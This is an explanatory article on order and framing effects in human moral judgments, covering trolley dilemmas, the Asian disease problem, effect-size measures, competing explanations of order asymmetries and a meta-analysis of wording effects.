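# Order and framing effects in human moral judgments

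## What counts as a framing effect in moral judgment

A framing effect is a change in someone's judgment caused by how a case is presented, when the facts that matter to the judgment stay the same. In moral psychology, the judgment is a verdict about right and wrong, and the case is usually a sacrificial dilemma, a short story in which killing or harming one person would save several others. Since the 1990s, researchers have reported that people's answers change when an experimenter rewords the story, tells a different story first, changes who does the killing, or translates the text into a language the reader learned later in life. Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about how large these changes are and whether they discredit the answers.

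### The trolley cases

Most of these experiments borrow two stories that philosophers wrote for another purpose. Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) describes the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot assumed people would say without hesitation that the driver should steer toward the one man. She compared the driver with a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The judge would also be trading one life for five, but most people find this appalling.

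The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *The Trolley Problem* (1985), gave the story the two forms that experimenters now use. In the first, usually called Switch, a passer-by sees a trolley heading for five workmen and can throw a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson thought the passer-by may do it. In the second, usually called Push, though many authors call it Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to shove a very large man off a footbridge into its path. Everybody she asked said this would be wrong. Details vary between experiments. For example, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, used a runaway boxcar and a hiker with a heavy backpack, and asked people to rate each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). An answer that accepts the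 sacrifice because it saves more people is called utilitarian, whatever moral theory the person holds.

Foot was examining the doctrine of double effect, a principle usually credited to Thomas Aquinas and prominent in Catholic arguments about abortion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The good must also be large enough to justify the harm. Thomson's test for whether an agent uses somebody as a means is whether the agent could still have achieved the good if the victim had vanished just before the agent acted. The passer-by in Switch could still save the five, but in Push nothing would stop the trolley without the large man.

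The doctrine therefore seems to explain why people accept Switch and reject Push, but it has rivals. Foot herself came to prefer a distinction between the strict duty not to injure people and the weaker duty to help them. The driver must injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure the fewest, whereas the judge would be injuring one man in order to help others. Thomson replied that this fails for the passer-by, who injures nobody by walking on. She also doubted the means test. If the side track looped back toward the five, so that only the one man's body kept the trolley from reaching them, she thought the passer-by could still turn it, although he would now need the man there. Her own answer appealed to rights. The passer-by redirects an existing threat onto fewer people, and turning a trolley doesn't in itself violate anyone's rights, whereas shoving a man off a bridge does.

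Switch and Push also differ in bodily contact, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a third case, Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Drop involves a lever, as in Switch, but the victim is used as a means, as in Push.

A framing effect would be a change in someone's verdict on Switch itself, caused by how the case is presented. Approving of Switch and condemning Push is not a framing effect, because the two acts differ in ways that serious moral theories treat as important.

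### The disease problem

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) reported the best-known demonstration of a framing effect in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They gave short questionnaires to students in classrooms at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak that threatened to kill 600 people, and to say which of two programs they favored. One group of 152 chose between programs A and B. Another group of 155 read the same cover story and chose between programs C and D.

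| Wording | Program | Outcome | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | A | 200 people live for certain | 72% |
| "Saved" | B | One chance in three of saving all 600, two in three of saving nobody | 28% |
| "Die" | C | 400 people die for certain | 22% |
| "Die" | D | One chance in three that nobody dies, two in three that all 600 do | 78% |

Program A saves 200 of the 600 people and program C lets 400 die, so they have the same result. B and D are the same gamble, which also saves 200 people on average. Anyone who prefers A ought to prefer C, yet a large majority chose the safe program when it was described as A and only a small minority chose it when it was described as C. Tversky and Kahneman reported the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Some critics deny that the "saved" and "die" wordings convey the same information, and much of the later debate is about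 that objection.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. The theory holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral reference point, and that each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before it. Saving 200 people therefore seems more than a third as good as saving 600, so saving 200 for certain looks better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Losing 400 people feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so the certain loss looks worse than the gamble. The theory adds that people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which strengthens the preference in each version.

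The students' answers may not be *moral* judgments, since they only said which program they favored. The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton (2014) left the 1981 result out of her survey, *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, because choosing a course of action differs from evaluating its moral status. She also suspected that questions about preference produce larger shifts than questions about right and wrong. Schwitzgebel and Cushman counted the problem as moral because other people's lives are at stake. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) also included it in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which the unmodified disease problem supplied 116 of the effect sizes. Including it was a little awkward, because their rules excluded studies that ask only for a choice or preference. It is therefore worth checking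 how much of any summary figure for "moral framing effects" comes from this one scenario.

### Three ways to state the size of a shift

The simplest measure of a framing effect is the difference in percentage points between groups. In one group, 72% of people chose the safe program, compared with 22% in the other, a gap of 50 points.

An odds ratio instead divides the odds of a choice under one wording by the odds under the other, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds of choosing the safe program were 72 to 28, or about 2.6, under the "saved" wording and 22 to 78, or about 0.28, under the "die" wording, which gives an odds ratio of roughly 9. The share of people choosing the safe program was a little over three times as high under the "saved" wording, not nine times. The same percentage-point change also produces a larger odds ratio near the ends of the scale. A move from 45% to 55%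 has an odds ratio of about 1.5, while a move from 85% to 95% has one of about 3.4. Percentage-point differences and odds ratios can therefore rank the same pair of experiments differently.

When people answer on a rating scale, researchers generally report the effect size *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. For example, if one group rates Switch at 4.0 on the seven-point scale and another group, reading a different wording, rates it at 4.6, a standard deviation of 1.5 gives a *d* of 0.6 divided by 1.5, or 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Percentages can also be converted to *d*. One standard formula multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by about 0.55, which gives a *d* of about 1.2 for the 1981 result.

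Comparing *d* directly between between-subject and within-subject designs is a mistake, as McDonald and colleagues point out. In a between-subject design, like the example above, different people read the two versions. In a within-subject design, the same people read both, and the average change is usually divided by the standard deviation of people's changes in rating. If ratings rise by the same 0.6 on average and the changes have a standard deviation of 1.0, *d* is 0.6 instead of 0.4, even though the ratings have moved no further.

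### Which differences count as mere framing

Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean the chooser's conception of the acts, the possible outcomes and their likelihood. The wording of the problem and the chooser's norms and habits shape that conception. The two compared frames to viewpoints on a landscape. Which of two mountains looks taller may depend on where a hiker stands, but a sound judgment of their heights should not.

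Psychologists and behavioral economists often reserve "framing effect" for changes of wording. Demaree-Cotton follows the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in using the term more widely, to include order effects, in which the verdict on a case depends on which cases came before it. The wider usage suits moral questions better, because neither the order of two stories on a questionnaire nor the choice between two synonyms is a reason for a verdict. To look for an order effect, an experimenter gives half the participants Push and then Switch, gives the other half Switch and then Push, and compares the two groups' answers to Switch, which is worded the same for both. An early paper, *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996), tested both kinds of change. "Kill" and "save" wordings strongly influenced the answers, while order mattered in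 one series of dilemmas and had no major effect in two others.

Every finding of a framing effect rests on the moral assumption that the feature the experimenter varied has no bearing on whether the act is right, and no experiment can establish that assumption. Schwitzgebel and Cushman acknowledge this, describing biasing factors as ones they assume philosophers would not endorse as legitimate on reflection.

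Everyone would agree that some features of a case are morally irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton gives the example of a person who judges that turning the trolley is wrong. That person is committed to the same verdict when somebody reads the story aloud in a Scottish accent, and if the accent changed the answer, at least one of the two answers would be mistaken. McDonald and colleagues excluded experiments that changed the number of workmen on the track from 5 to 15, because the ten additional lives are plainly relevant.

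The hard cases lie between these, and the identity of the agent is the best example. In a 2008 experiment by Nadelhoffer and Feltz, which Demaree-Cotton includes in her survey, 65% of participants judged it permissible to kill one person to save five when the agent was "you", and 90% did when the agent was "John". Sinnott-Armstrong counts a change of agent as morally irrelevant, so he treats the 25-point gap as a framing effect and evidence of unreliability. Demaree-Cotton doubts this because people know things about themselves that they do not know about John, including their likely motives, how the act would affect them afterward and whether they could carry it out, and any of these might be relevant to the verdict. Her argument is plausible, but it does not show that participants used such knowledge. Until someone shows whether they did, the gap is a difference between actor and observer,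 and calling it an error requires further argument.

### The judge's surroundings

McDonald and colleagues separate effects of presentation, such as wording and order, from effects of the judge's own circumstances, such as a bad smell in the room. Neither kind of factor bears on whether the act is right, and some authors use "framing effect" for both. But the evidence for effects of the judge's circumstances is much weaker, and evidence for one kind should not count as evidence for the other.

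Smells and other sources of disgust have had the most attention. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 published and unpublished studies that tried to disgust people before or during a moral judgment task. Disgust made verdicts harsher by an average *d* of 0.11, which fell to −0.01 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, found an average effect size of 0.40, on a scale close to *d*, across 101 studies. But 49 of those were correlational, and many measured how easily a person feels disgust in general, so the result doesn't show how much a smell changes moral judgment.

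In *Scents of right and wrong*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 36 undergraduates in Guangzhou judge the same six misdeeds in three sessions two weeks apart, each time with an open bottle of strawberry essence, fishy essence or plain water in front of them. The students condemned acts of harm, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more severely with the fishy smell than with the strawberry one. Their verdicts on acts of impurity, such as drinking urine, did not change. The sample was small and the effect appeared in only one domain, so the study is only weak evidence against the pooled estimate from 2015.

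### Why ethics and machine learning both need an answer

Moral philosophers use verdicts on cases roughly as scientists use observations. Foot and Thomson each tested principles against what people say about trams, surgeons and footbridges, and dropped or repaired the principles that conflicted with those verdicts. If the verdicts depend on the wording, the principles are less well supported than they appear, and Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects make moral judgments too unreliable to stand without supporting argument. A framing effect differs from an ordinary change of mind. Thomson later argued that the passer-by should *not* turn the trolley, and she gave reasons that others could examine, whereas a participant whose answer depends on the version of the questionnaire has no such reason for the difference.

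The same verdicts have begun to matter to engineers. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a self-driving car that could avoid a collision by swerving onto a sidewalk, and questions whether judgments about a story as abstract as Switch are reliable enough to serve as a precedent for programming the car. A car may have duties to its passengers that a passer-by does not have to five strangers, and pedestrians have not accepted the risks that drivers have.

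AI developers also train and score models on people's recorded moral answers, treating those answers as correct. Suppose a developer gave the disease problem to a few hundred people and stored the majority's choice. With the 1981 percentages, the stored answer would be the safe program under the "saved" wording and the gamble under the "die" wording. A model trained on that answer would learn an attitude to risking lives that depended on which wording the developer happened to use.

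## Experiments that change the order of the dilemmas

Experimenters need to know how people judge a case on its own before they can say that an earlier story changed the verdict. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) therefore measure order effects against this baseline in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*. In most experiments, the baseline comes from the participants who see the case first.

### Switch falls after Push

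Wiegmann and colleagues began with the 1996 experiments of Petrinovich and O'Neill, who had reported a clear order effect in only one of three series of dilemmas. Some participants saw each series ordered from the most acceptable action to the least, and the rest saw it in reverse. Petrinovich and O'Neill had tested whether order changed the pattern of answers across a whole series, which can miss a change in a single dilemma.

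Wiegmann and colleagues compared the cases one at a time. One series that had seemed unaffected began with Switch, followed by a brain scan that would kill a healthy person and save five, and ended with cutting up a healthy person for his organs. On a scale from −5 to +5, average agreement with pulling the switch was 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it came last. Ratings of the other two cases hardly changed. In the series of only trolley cases, ratings of Switch and a variant with a button both shifted, while ratings of Push did not. But each comparison is based on about sixty people, and searching old data for the cases that shifted makes a chance finding more likely. The reanalysis led to the hypothesis that an action people normally accept loses approval when it follows one they reject, while approval of the rejected action doesn't change.

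Other experiments fit the hypothesis. In *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment* (2009), Lombrozo gave 336 people, mostly Berkeley undergraduates, a questionnaire that included trolley cases. A third of them read both Switch and Push. On a six-point scale of permissibility, those who read Switch first rated turning the train at 4.59, and those who read Push first rated it at 3.80, a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations. Wiegmann and colleagues also describe a 2008 experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, in which 94% of people accepted Switch when it came first and 78% did when it followed Push. In the same experiment, 46% accepted Push in one order and 48% in the other.

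Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, ran the comparison repeatedly with participants from a British online panel. Participants rated whether someone should carry out the action, from 1 ("certainly no") to 6 ("certainly yes"). The first three rows of the table pair Switch with Push. The last row pools stories about a burning house, a shark and poisonous fumes. Each story had one version built like Switch, which people tended to accept, and one built like Push, which they tended to reject.

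| Pair | Accepted case, seen first | Accepted case, seen second | Rejected case, seen first | Rejected case, seen second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch and Push, three lives saved | 4.40 | 3.51 | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| The same pair in a later experiment | 4.52 | 3.39 | 2.41 | 2.70 |
| Switch and Push, 1,000 lives saved | 4.94 | 3.66 | 3.08 | 3.37 |
| House, shark and fumes | 3.87 | 3.33 | 2.60 | 2.69 |

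Ratings of the accepted case fell by between 0.5 and 1.3 points every time. Ratings of the rejected case rose slightly in all four rows, but never by a statistically significant amount. Switch may therefore have a real effect on Push that is too small to detect with these samples. The estimates of that effect are all below 0.2 standard deviations, while the effect of Push on Switch is between 0.6 and 0.9. The low starting point of Push doesn't explain why its rating changes so little, since a rating of 2.4 on a six-point scale has plenty of room to rise.

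Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, repeated the pairing with 162 English speakers on the online platform Prolific. Ratings of Switch were again lower after Push, by 0.60 standard deviations, and ratings of Push again did not change. In a new sample in the same paper, ratings of Switch dropped by 0.69 standard deviations. Wiegmann is an author of most of these papers, but Lanteri's group and Lombrozo also found the pattern, and Lombrozo was not looking for it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that professional philosophers are no less subject to order effects than other people. Wiegmann, Lombrozo and their coauthors recruited participants from Göttingen, Berkeley, a British panel and English speakers online, so their results cannot show that the asymmetry holds in other cultures.

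### Five cases in small steps

The largest shift comes from Wiegmann and colleagues' own experiment, which put three intermediate cases between Switch and Push. Fifty people in Göttingen rated all five cases on a six-point scale, half starting with Switch and half with Push. A separate sample of 100 students had each rated one case.

| What the agent would do to save three workers | Rated alone | Series starting with Switch | Series starting with Push |
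|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: turn the train onto a side track, where it kills one person | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |
| Run Over: send an empty train into its path, which runs over one person on the way | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Redirect: send a train with one person inside into its path | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Trap: open a trapdoor under a person on a bridge | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Push: shove a large person off the bridge | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |

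When Switch came first, 17 of 25 people agreed with turning the train, but when it came last, 17 of 25 disagreed. Wiegmann and colleagues also followed individuals through the series, and disagreement carried over from one case to the next far more reliably than agreement. Of the 20 people who started by rejecting Push, only three had moved to agreement by the time they reached Switch. Of the 17 who started by accepting Switch, 11 had moved to disagreement by the time they reached Push.

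Trap did not quite fit the hypothesis. People who read it alone rated it slightly below the middle of the scale, so on average they did not accept the action, yet its rating was still more than a point lower when people read it after Push. Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that a case can lose approval whenever the one before it is clearly worse.

They attribute the unusually large effect to the small steps, which make it hard to notice any point where the cases become different in kind. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The people who read Switch last had also read four other cases first, rather than one. With 25 people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller than the 0.95 standard deviations observed.

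### The Loop case

Psychologists tend to treat the shift in judgments about Switch as a fact about how people reason. For philosophers, the shift matters more in Loop, Thomson's case in which the side track curves back toward the five, because her objection to the doctrine of double effect depends on the judgment that the passer-by may still turn the trolley.

Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011), in *Putting the Trolley in Order*, found that people's verdict on Loop varies with the case they read before it. According to Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, more people accepted turning the trolley in Loop after reading Switch than after reading a version of Push. In that version, a button slides the bystander in front of the trolley on a moving platform, so nobody touches him. Liao and colleagues conclude that the finding undermines the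 use of intuitions about Loop as evidence. The comparison cannot show whether Push lowered approval of Loop or Switch raised it, but their conclusion does not depend on the answer.

### Consistency with the first answer

The simplest explanation of these results is that people try to be consistent. A participant who has just said that nobody should kill one person to save three feels some pressure to give a similar answer to Switch, where the numbers are the same. Consistency alone predicts a shift in both directions, because someone who has just accepted Switch should feel the same pressure to accept Push. According to Wiegmann and Waldmann, Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore proposed in 2012 that the two intuitions also differ in strength. In their account, an emotional reaction makes the intuition against Push strong enough to override the milder intuition in favor of Switch, but the milder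 one cannot override it.

Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, had some participants read Push without rating it and then rate Switch. The average rating of Switch was 4.35 among people who saw only that dilemma and 3.37 among people who had first read and rated Push. Reading Push without rating it lowered the average by about as much. The shift therefore does not require people to have recorded an answer that they then try to match, although they may well reach a verdict on Push without being asked.

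The second is the row with 1,000 lives in the earlier table. If firm judgments change weak ones, making Switch firmer and Push less firm should reverse the asymmetry. Raising the number of lives from three to 1,000 moved ratings of Switch toward the top of the scale and ratings of Push toward the middle, but the asymmetry did not change. However, Wiegmann and Waldmann inferred confidence from how extreme the ratings were and did not ask people how sure they felt.

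The third test uses a case called PosPush. Three people are standing on the track, and if nobody acts, the train will kill them and their bodies will stop it. Someone can push them off the track, which saves them, but the train then runs on and kills one person further down. In both PosPush and Push, one person dies and three are saved, so people who want to be consistent should rate PosPush lower after seeing Push. Among 138 people, PosPush did not score lower after Push (4.34) than when it came first (4.27), and seeing PosPush first did not change the ratings of Push either.

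Consistency may still matter to some people. Lombrozo asked her participants about general principles, such as whether lying is never permissible or is permissible when it does more good than harm. Among those who leaned toward judging acts by their results, ratings of Switch and Push were more similar when each person read both dilemmas than when each read only one. The other participants did not show this difference.

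### Emotion left over from the first case

A second explanation draws on a finding by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues that Push-like cases are more likely than Switch-like ones to activate brain regions associated with emotion. On this view, readers who see Push first are still horrified by the shove when they judge Switch, and this affects their verdict, whereas reading Switch first arouses little emotion that could carry over to Push.

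If lingering emotion were enough to cause the effect, any upsetting story should lower the rating of Switch. Wiegmann and Okan had people read either a story about sex between a brother and sister or a news report about a couple who let their baby starve while they raised a virtual child in an online game. Neither story changed the rating of Switch, which was about 4.0, whereas Push lowered it to 3.28. They did not measure what people felt, so it's possible that the stories aroused the wrong kind of emotion. That objection applies less to their experiment with a version of Push in which the shove kills the man and saves nobody. This is surely no less horrible, yet it barely changed the rating of Switch (4.26, against 4.40 when Switch was presented alone). The ordinary version of Push lowered the rating as usual, and so did a story in which a doctor kills a healthy person for organs that would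 save three patients. Apparently the first case lowers the rating only if it involves trading some lives for others.

Mihailov and colleagues paired Switch with the trapdoor case, which involves no shove and arouses less emotion. Order still changed the gap between the two ratings, which they count as evidence against the emotional account. This evidence is weak, because order did not significantly change the ratings of either case when they analyzed each one separately.

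People might also carry over a rule instead of a feeling. We usually give reasons for forbidding something and seldom for allowing it, so people who condemn Push may formulate a rule against killing and then apply it to Switch. Wiegmann and Okan tried to produce the opposite effect by having 36 students justify their verdicts on Switch and, in another experiment, by putting a case before Switch in which the agent can rescue either three people or one. Neither raised approval of the cases that followed. This may mean that no rule carries over, or only that a rule about saving the most people is too weak to hold when people consider Push.

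### A causal path that carries over

Wiegmann and Waldmann's own explanation concerns which part of the story a reader attends to. In Switch, turning the train saves the three and leads to the death of the one, and neither result causes the other. If the train broke down just after it turned, the three would still live and nobody would die. A reader can therefore think of the act as leading to the rescue or to the death.

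In Push, the results form a single chain in which the shove causes the death and the death stops the train. A reader can think about the shove and the death without thinking about the rescue, but cannot trace the chain from the shove to the rescue without thinking about the death.

According to the theory, most people who read Push first focus on the killing. When they then read Switch, they notice that the act there also leads to a death, and they approve of it less. Most people who read Switch first focus on the saving. When they then read Push, they find no path from the act to the rescue that avoids the death, so their focus on saving does not carry over and their judgment of Push does not change. The theory also predicts that the first case affects judgments of the second only if people's usual verdicts on the two differ enough.

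PosPush reverses the chain, because pushing the three off the track saves them and their rescue lets the train reach the one. A reader can therefore consider the saving on its own, but not the death. The theory predicts that PosPush and Push will not affect judgments of each other, and they did not. It also predicts that PosPush will raise approval of Switch, which a theory about lingering horror does not. Approval rose from 4.28 to 4.69, but the increase was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction.

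In another experiment, people rated each act from 1 ("a clear case of killing") to 6 ("a clear case of saving"). Switch averaged 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 when it came after Push, while Push stayed near 2.5 in both orders. Wiegmann and Waldmann take this as direct evidence that attention shifts, but people who have come to disapprove of an act may call it killing because they disapprove of it.

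Andow's results fit the theory less well. Andow asked people whether the bystander's death was at least one moral reason against pushing the button in Switch, and whether saving the five was at least one reason in favor. If Push makes the killing more prominent, more people should agree about the reason against after reading Push. In the last of three experiments on order, with about 100 people in each group, fewer agreed after Push (78%) than when Switch came first (90%). Agreement about the reason in favor fell further, from 93% to 75%. One of the two earlier experiments found a fall only for the reason in favor, and the other found no significant change. These results don't refute the theory, but they more consistently suggest that people give less weight to the rescue after reading Push.

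### Breaking teacups to save teacups

Mihailov and colleagues also used scenarios by the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon in which teacups replace the victims. In one, a toy train is about to smash five teacups, and someone can divert it to a side track where it will break one. In the counterpart to Push, the only way to stop a toy truck is to throw a teacup at it. The causal structure matches the trolley cases, so the theory of causal paths predicts the usual asymmetry. The emotional account predicts no order effect, because teacups arouse little emotion.

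Neither prediction came true. Among 333 people who judged whether the act broke a household rule against breaking teacups, order made no difference. A second group of 311 judged whether the person *should* break one cup to save five, and order affected their judgments of both cases. They approved less of diverting the train after the throwing case, by 0.45 standard deviations, and more of throwing a cup after the train case, by 0.27.

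The kind of question does not explain the difference between the two groups. When Mihailov and colleagues asked about a rule against killing, with human victims, people were somewhat more likely to say that Switch broke the rule if they had read Push first, though the result narrowly missed significance. Mihailov and colleagues suggest that causal paths matter less when the thing sacrificed has no rights, and they describe the two-way effect as a puzzle that needs replication. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's account makes the effect less puzzling, because people have no strong intuition against throwing a teacup, so neither judgment is firm enough to keep the other from influencing it. But their account fails to explain PosPush, and no single explanation fits every experiment. When human lives are at stake, the theory of causal paths has best predicted which cases affect which.

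### Learning from a counterexample

The remaining explanation is that people treat the first case as evidence. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) starts from the principle that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people endorse this principle when they see it stated, but most also refuse to kill a healthy patient for his organs, which conflicts with it.

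Horne and colleagues had 195 online participants judge a set of short stories. For half of them the last story was the organ case, and for the rest it had no moral content. Everyone then marked their agreement with the principle on a sliding scale without numbers, which made the answer hard to remember. About six hours later, 67 returned, judged some unrelated stories and marked the scale again. Among those who returned, people who had read the organ case agreed less with the principle than the others, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay. A passing mood would probably have worn off by then. Two-thirds of the sample did not return, but their first answers were much like those of the people who did.

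This suggests that approval of Switch falls because it rests partly on the principle that saving more lives is better, and Push shows people that they do not accept that principle without limits. The account explains why a version of Push that saves nobody has no effect, since it is not a counterexample to the principle. It also fits Andow's finding that fewer people count the rescue as a reason after reading Push. But PosPush depends on the same principle, and reading Push does not change judgments of PosPush. In addition, Horne and colleagues measured belief in a principle rather than verdicts on Switch, so the link between the two is an inference.

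### Whether the shift could be reasonable

If people are learning from Push, they may not be making a mistake. In *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, Horne and Livengood (2017) examine the argument that intuitive judgments are unreliable because order affects them. They argue that its central principle can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the experiments support the claim that order matters, but the principle is false. On the second, the experiments only weakly support that claim, and the principle would also discredit memory, testimony, perception and careful reasoning, which depend on order in the same sense.

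A person who rates Switch after Push has thought about one more case than a person who rates Switch first. Changing one's mind after thinking about more cases is ordinary learning and is reasonable. It would be much harder to defend a difference in ratings between two people who had thought about the same cases in different orders.

The asymmetry is compatible with reasonable learning. Suppose someone is sure that Push is wrong, is unsure about Switch, and thinks the two are alike. That person should lower their opinion of Switch and leave their opinion of Push unchanged. But they should do so whichever case they read first, and the usual design cannot show whether they do, because people who start with Switch rate it before they read Push. Wiegmann and colleagues' program did not let participants change earlier ratings. A better test would ask people who start with Switch to rate it again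 after Push. If their ratings fell to the level of those who started with Push, the order would have affected only when they changed their minds.

Lombrozo's experiment comes closest to that test. Her participants read both cases before rating either, so both groups had the same information when they answered. The people who had Push first still rated Switch 0.79 points lower, and learning from an extra case cannot explain that gap. Only 112 people took part in this arm, and Lombrozo designed it to answer a different question, so a replication with a larger sample would be more useful than another demonstration that ratings of Switch fall after Push.

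## Experiments that change the wording

Someone who reads Push before Switch has another case to consider, which might justify a different answer to Switch. A change of wording gives no such reason to answer differently, because both groups read about the same people and the same outcomes. Experimenters have varied how they describe the act, how they describe the outcomes, and the word they use to ask for a verdict.

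### Saving five or killing one

In the first study of their 1996 paper, Petrinovich and O'Neill gave people dilemmas in which one set of individuals or another would die. Half read a Kill wording and half a Save wording. In Switch, everyone knew that pulling the lever would leave five workmen alive and one dead, but people were more likely to agree with pulling it when the wording presented it as saving the five than when it presented it as killing the one on the side track.

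Demaree-Cotton regards this change of wording as irrelevant to the verdict, like the accent in which somebody reads the story aloud. But she left Petrinovich and O'Neill's study out of her survey, along with the disease problem, because participants were not asked for a specifically moral judgment in either.

The two wordings also mention different results of the same act. "Saves five" could be true without "kills one", and vice versa. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes the political scientist James Druckman's distinction between equivalency framing, which states the same fact in two ways, and emphasis framing, which draws attention to different facts. Calling aid to the poor either a humanitarian act or a government expense is emphasis framing, and so is the Kill and Save wording of Switch.

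Some philosophers think that emphasis can reasonably affect a verdict. José Luis Bermúdez's example is Agamemnon, who can see the killing of his daughter Iphigenia as obedience to the goddess Artemis or as murder. Each description gives him a different reason, so Bermúdez thinks it can be rational to evaluate the killing differently under each, even when he knows that both describe the same act. This defense works less well for Switch, because participants already had both the reason for turning the trolley and the reason against it, and the wording only repeated one of them.

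### The disease problem in larger samples

The disease problem is the standard case of equivalency framing. The 50-point gap that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1981 was unusually large. According to Kühberger, a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of such problems found that 63% of participants chose the certain option under the "saved" wording and 41% under the "die" wording, a gap of 22 points. *Online panels in social science research* reports corresponding figures of 74% and 41% for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 64% and 37% for a second online panel whose members had seldom seen the problem before.

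The effect does not depend on journals' preference for positive results. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 well-known experiments with 36 samples totaling 6,344 people, and reported the results from every sample. Kühberger puts their result for the disease problem at a *d* of 0.60. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, gave a version of the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries. The effect was somewhat larger than in Klein's samples and varied considerably between countries. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that even high levels of academic expertise did not reduce framing effects.

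### The meta-analysis of moral framing effects

McDonald and colleagues searched three databases to find out whether wording has the same effect in other moral scenarios. They screened 3,613 articles and kept 109, which reported 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment had to describe the same options both positively and negatively, with the same expected outcome under both descriptions. The researchers included an article only if two of them agreed.

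The average effect in between-subject designs was a *d* of 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). The average in the 19 articles with within-subject designs was 0.67, but the two figures are not on comparable scales. McDonald and colleagues estimate that chance accounts for only about a fifth of the variation among the between-subject results. They also estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so effects of 0.2 and 0.8 would both be quite ordinary.

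| Comparison (between-subject designs) | Average *d* | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem / all other scenarios | 0.55 / 0.46 | Yes |
| Original disease problem / modified versions of it | 0.54 / 0.53 | No |
| Lives at stake / no lives at stake | 0.51 / 0.43 | No |
| Students / other people | 0.52 / 0.46 | No |
| In person / online | 0.50 / 0.50 | No |

McDonald and colleagues conclude from the third row that wording matters as much when no lives are at stake as when they are. However, only 25 effect sizes came from scenarios where no lives were at stake, against 214 from life-and-death scenarios, so the analysis could have missed a moderate difference.

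### How the correction for publication bias works

Small studies produce erratic estimates. If researchers published all of them, about as many would fall far above the true effect as far below it. A funnel plot graphs each study's effect size against its precision. Large studies cluster near the average, and small ones spread out evenly on both sides. If journals reject small studies with weak results, one side of the funnel is partly empty.

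McDonald and colleagues found few small studies with weak effects, and a formal test confirmed that less precise studies tended to report larger effects. Many results also fell close to the threshold for statistical significance, which would be unlikely by chance. They suspect that journals selected significant results or that researchers adjusted their analyses until they got them.

McDonald and colleagues then applied trim-and-fill, which removes the most extreme results on the crowded side until the plot is symmetrical and takes the average of the remaining studies as the new center. It then restores the removed studies and adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side of that center. This added 93 invented results to the 243 real ones, and the average fell from 0.50 to 0.22, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.28.

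This correction is probably too severe, at least for the disease problem. The method attributes all asymmetry to missing studies, but small studies can also report larger effects for other reasons, such as a stronger manipulation. Klein and colleagues did not select results by outcome and still found an effect of about 0.60, close to the uncorrected 0.55. If the 116 results from the original disease problem average 0.60, and every result counts equally, the other 127 would have to average about −0.13 for the overall average to be 0.22. It is hard to believe that the wording in those 127 pushed people in the opposite direction on average, because 91 of them are modified disease problems. Kühberger also describes a 2018 meta-analysis of risky choices in general, in which correcting for publication bias left an effect of 0.52.

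### What the average says about trolley cases

Neither figure is a good estimate of the effect of wording on trolley cases, because 207 of the 243 results came from the disease problem or a modification of it. McDonald and colleagues do not report an average for the remaining 36, but the averages they do report imply one of roughly 0.3 before any correction, again if every result counts equally. That average also mixes trolley cases with unrelated scenarios.

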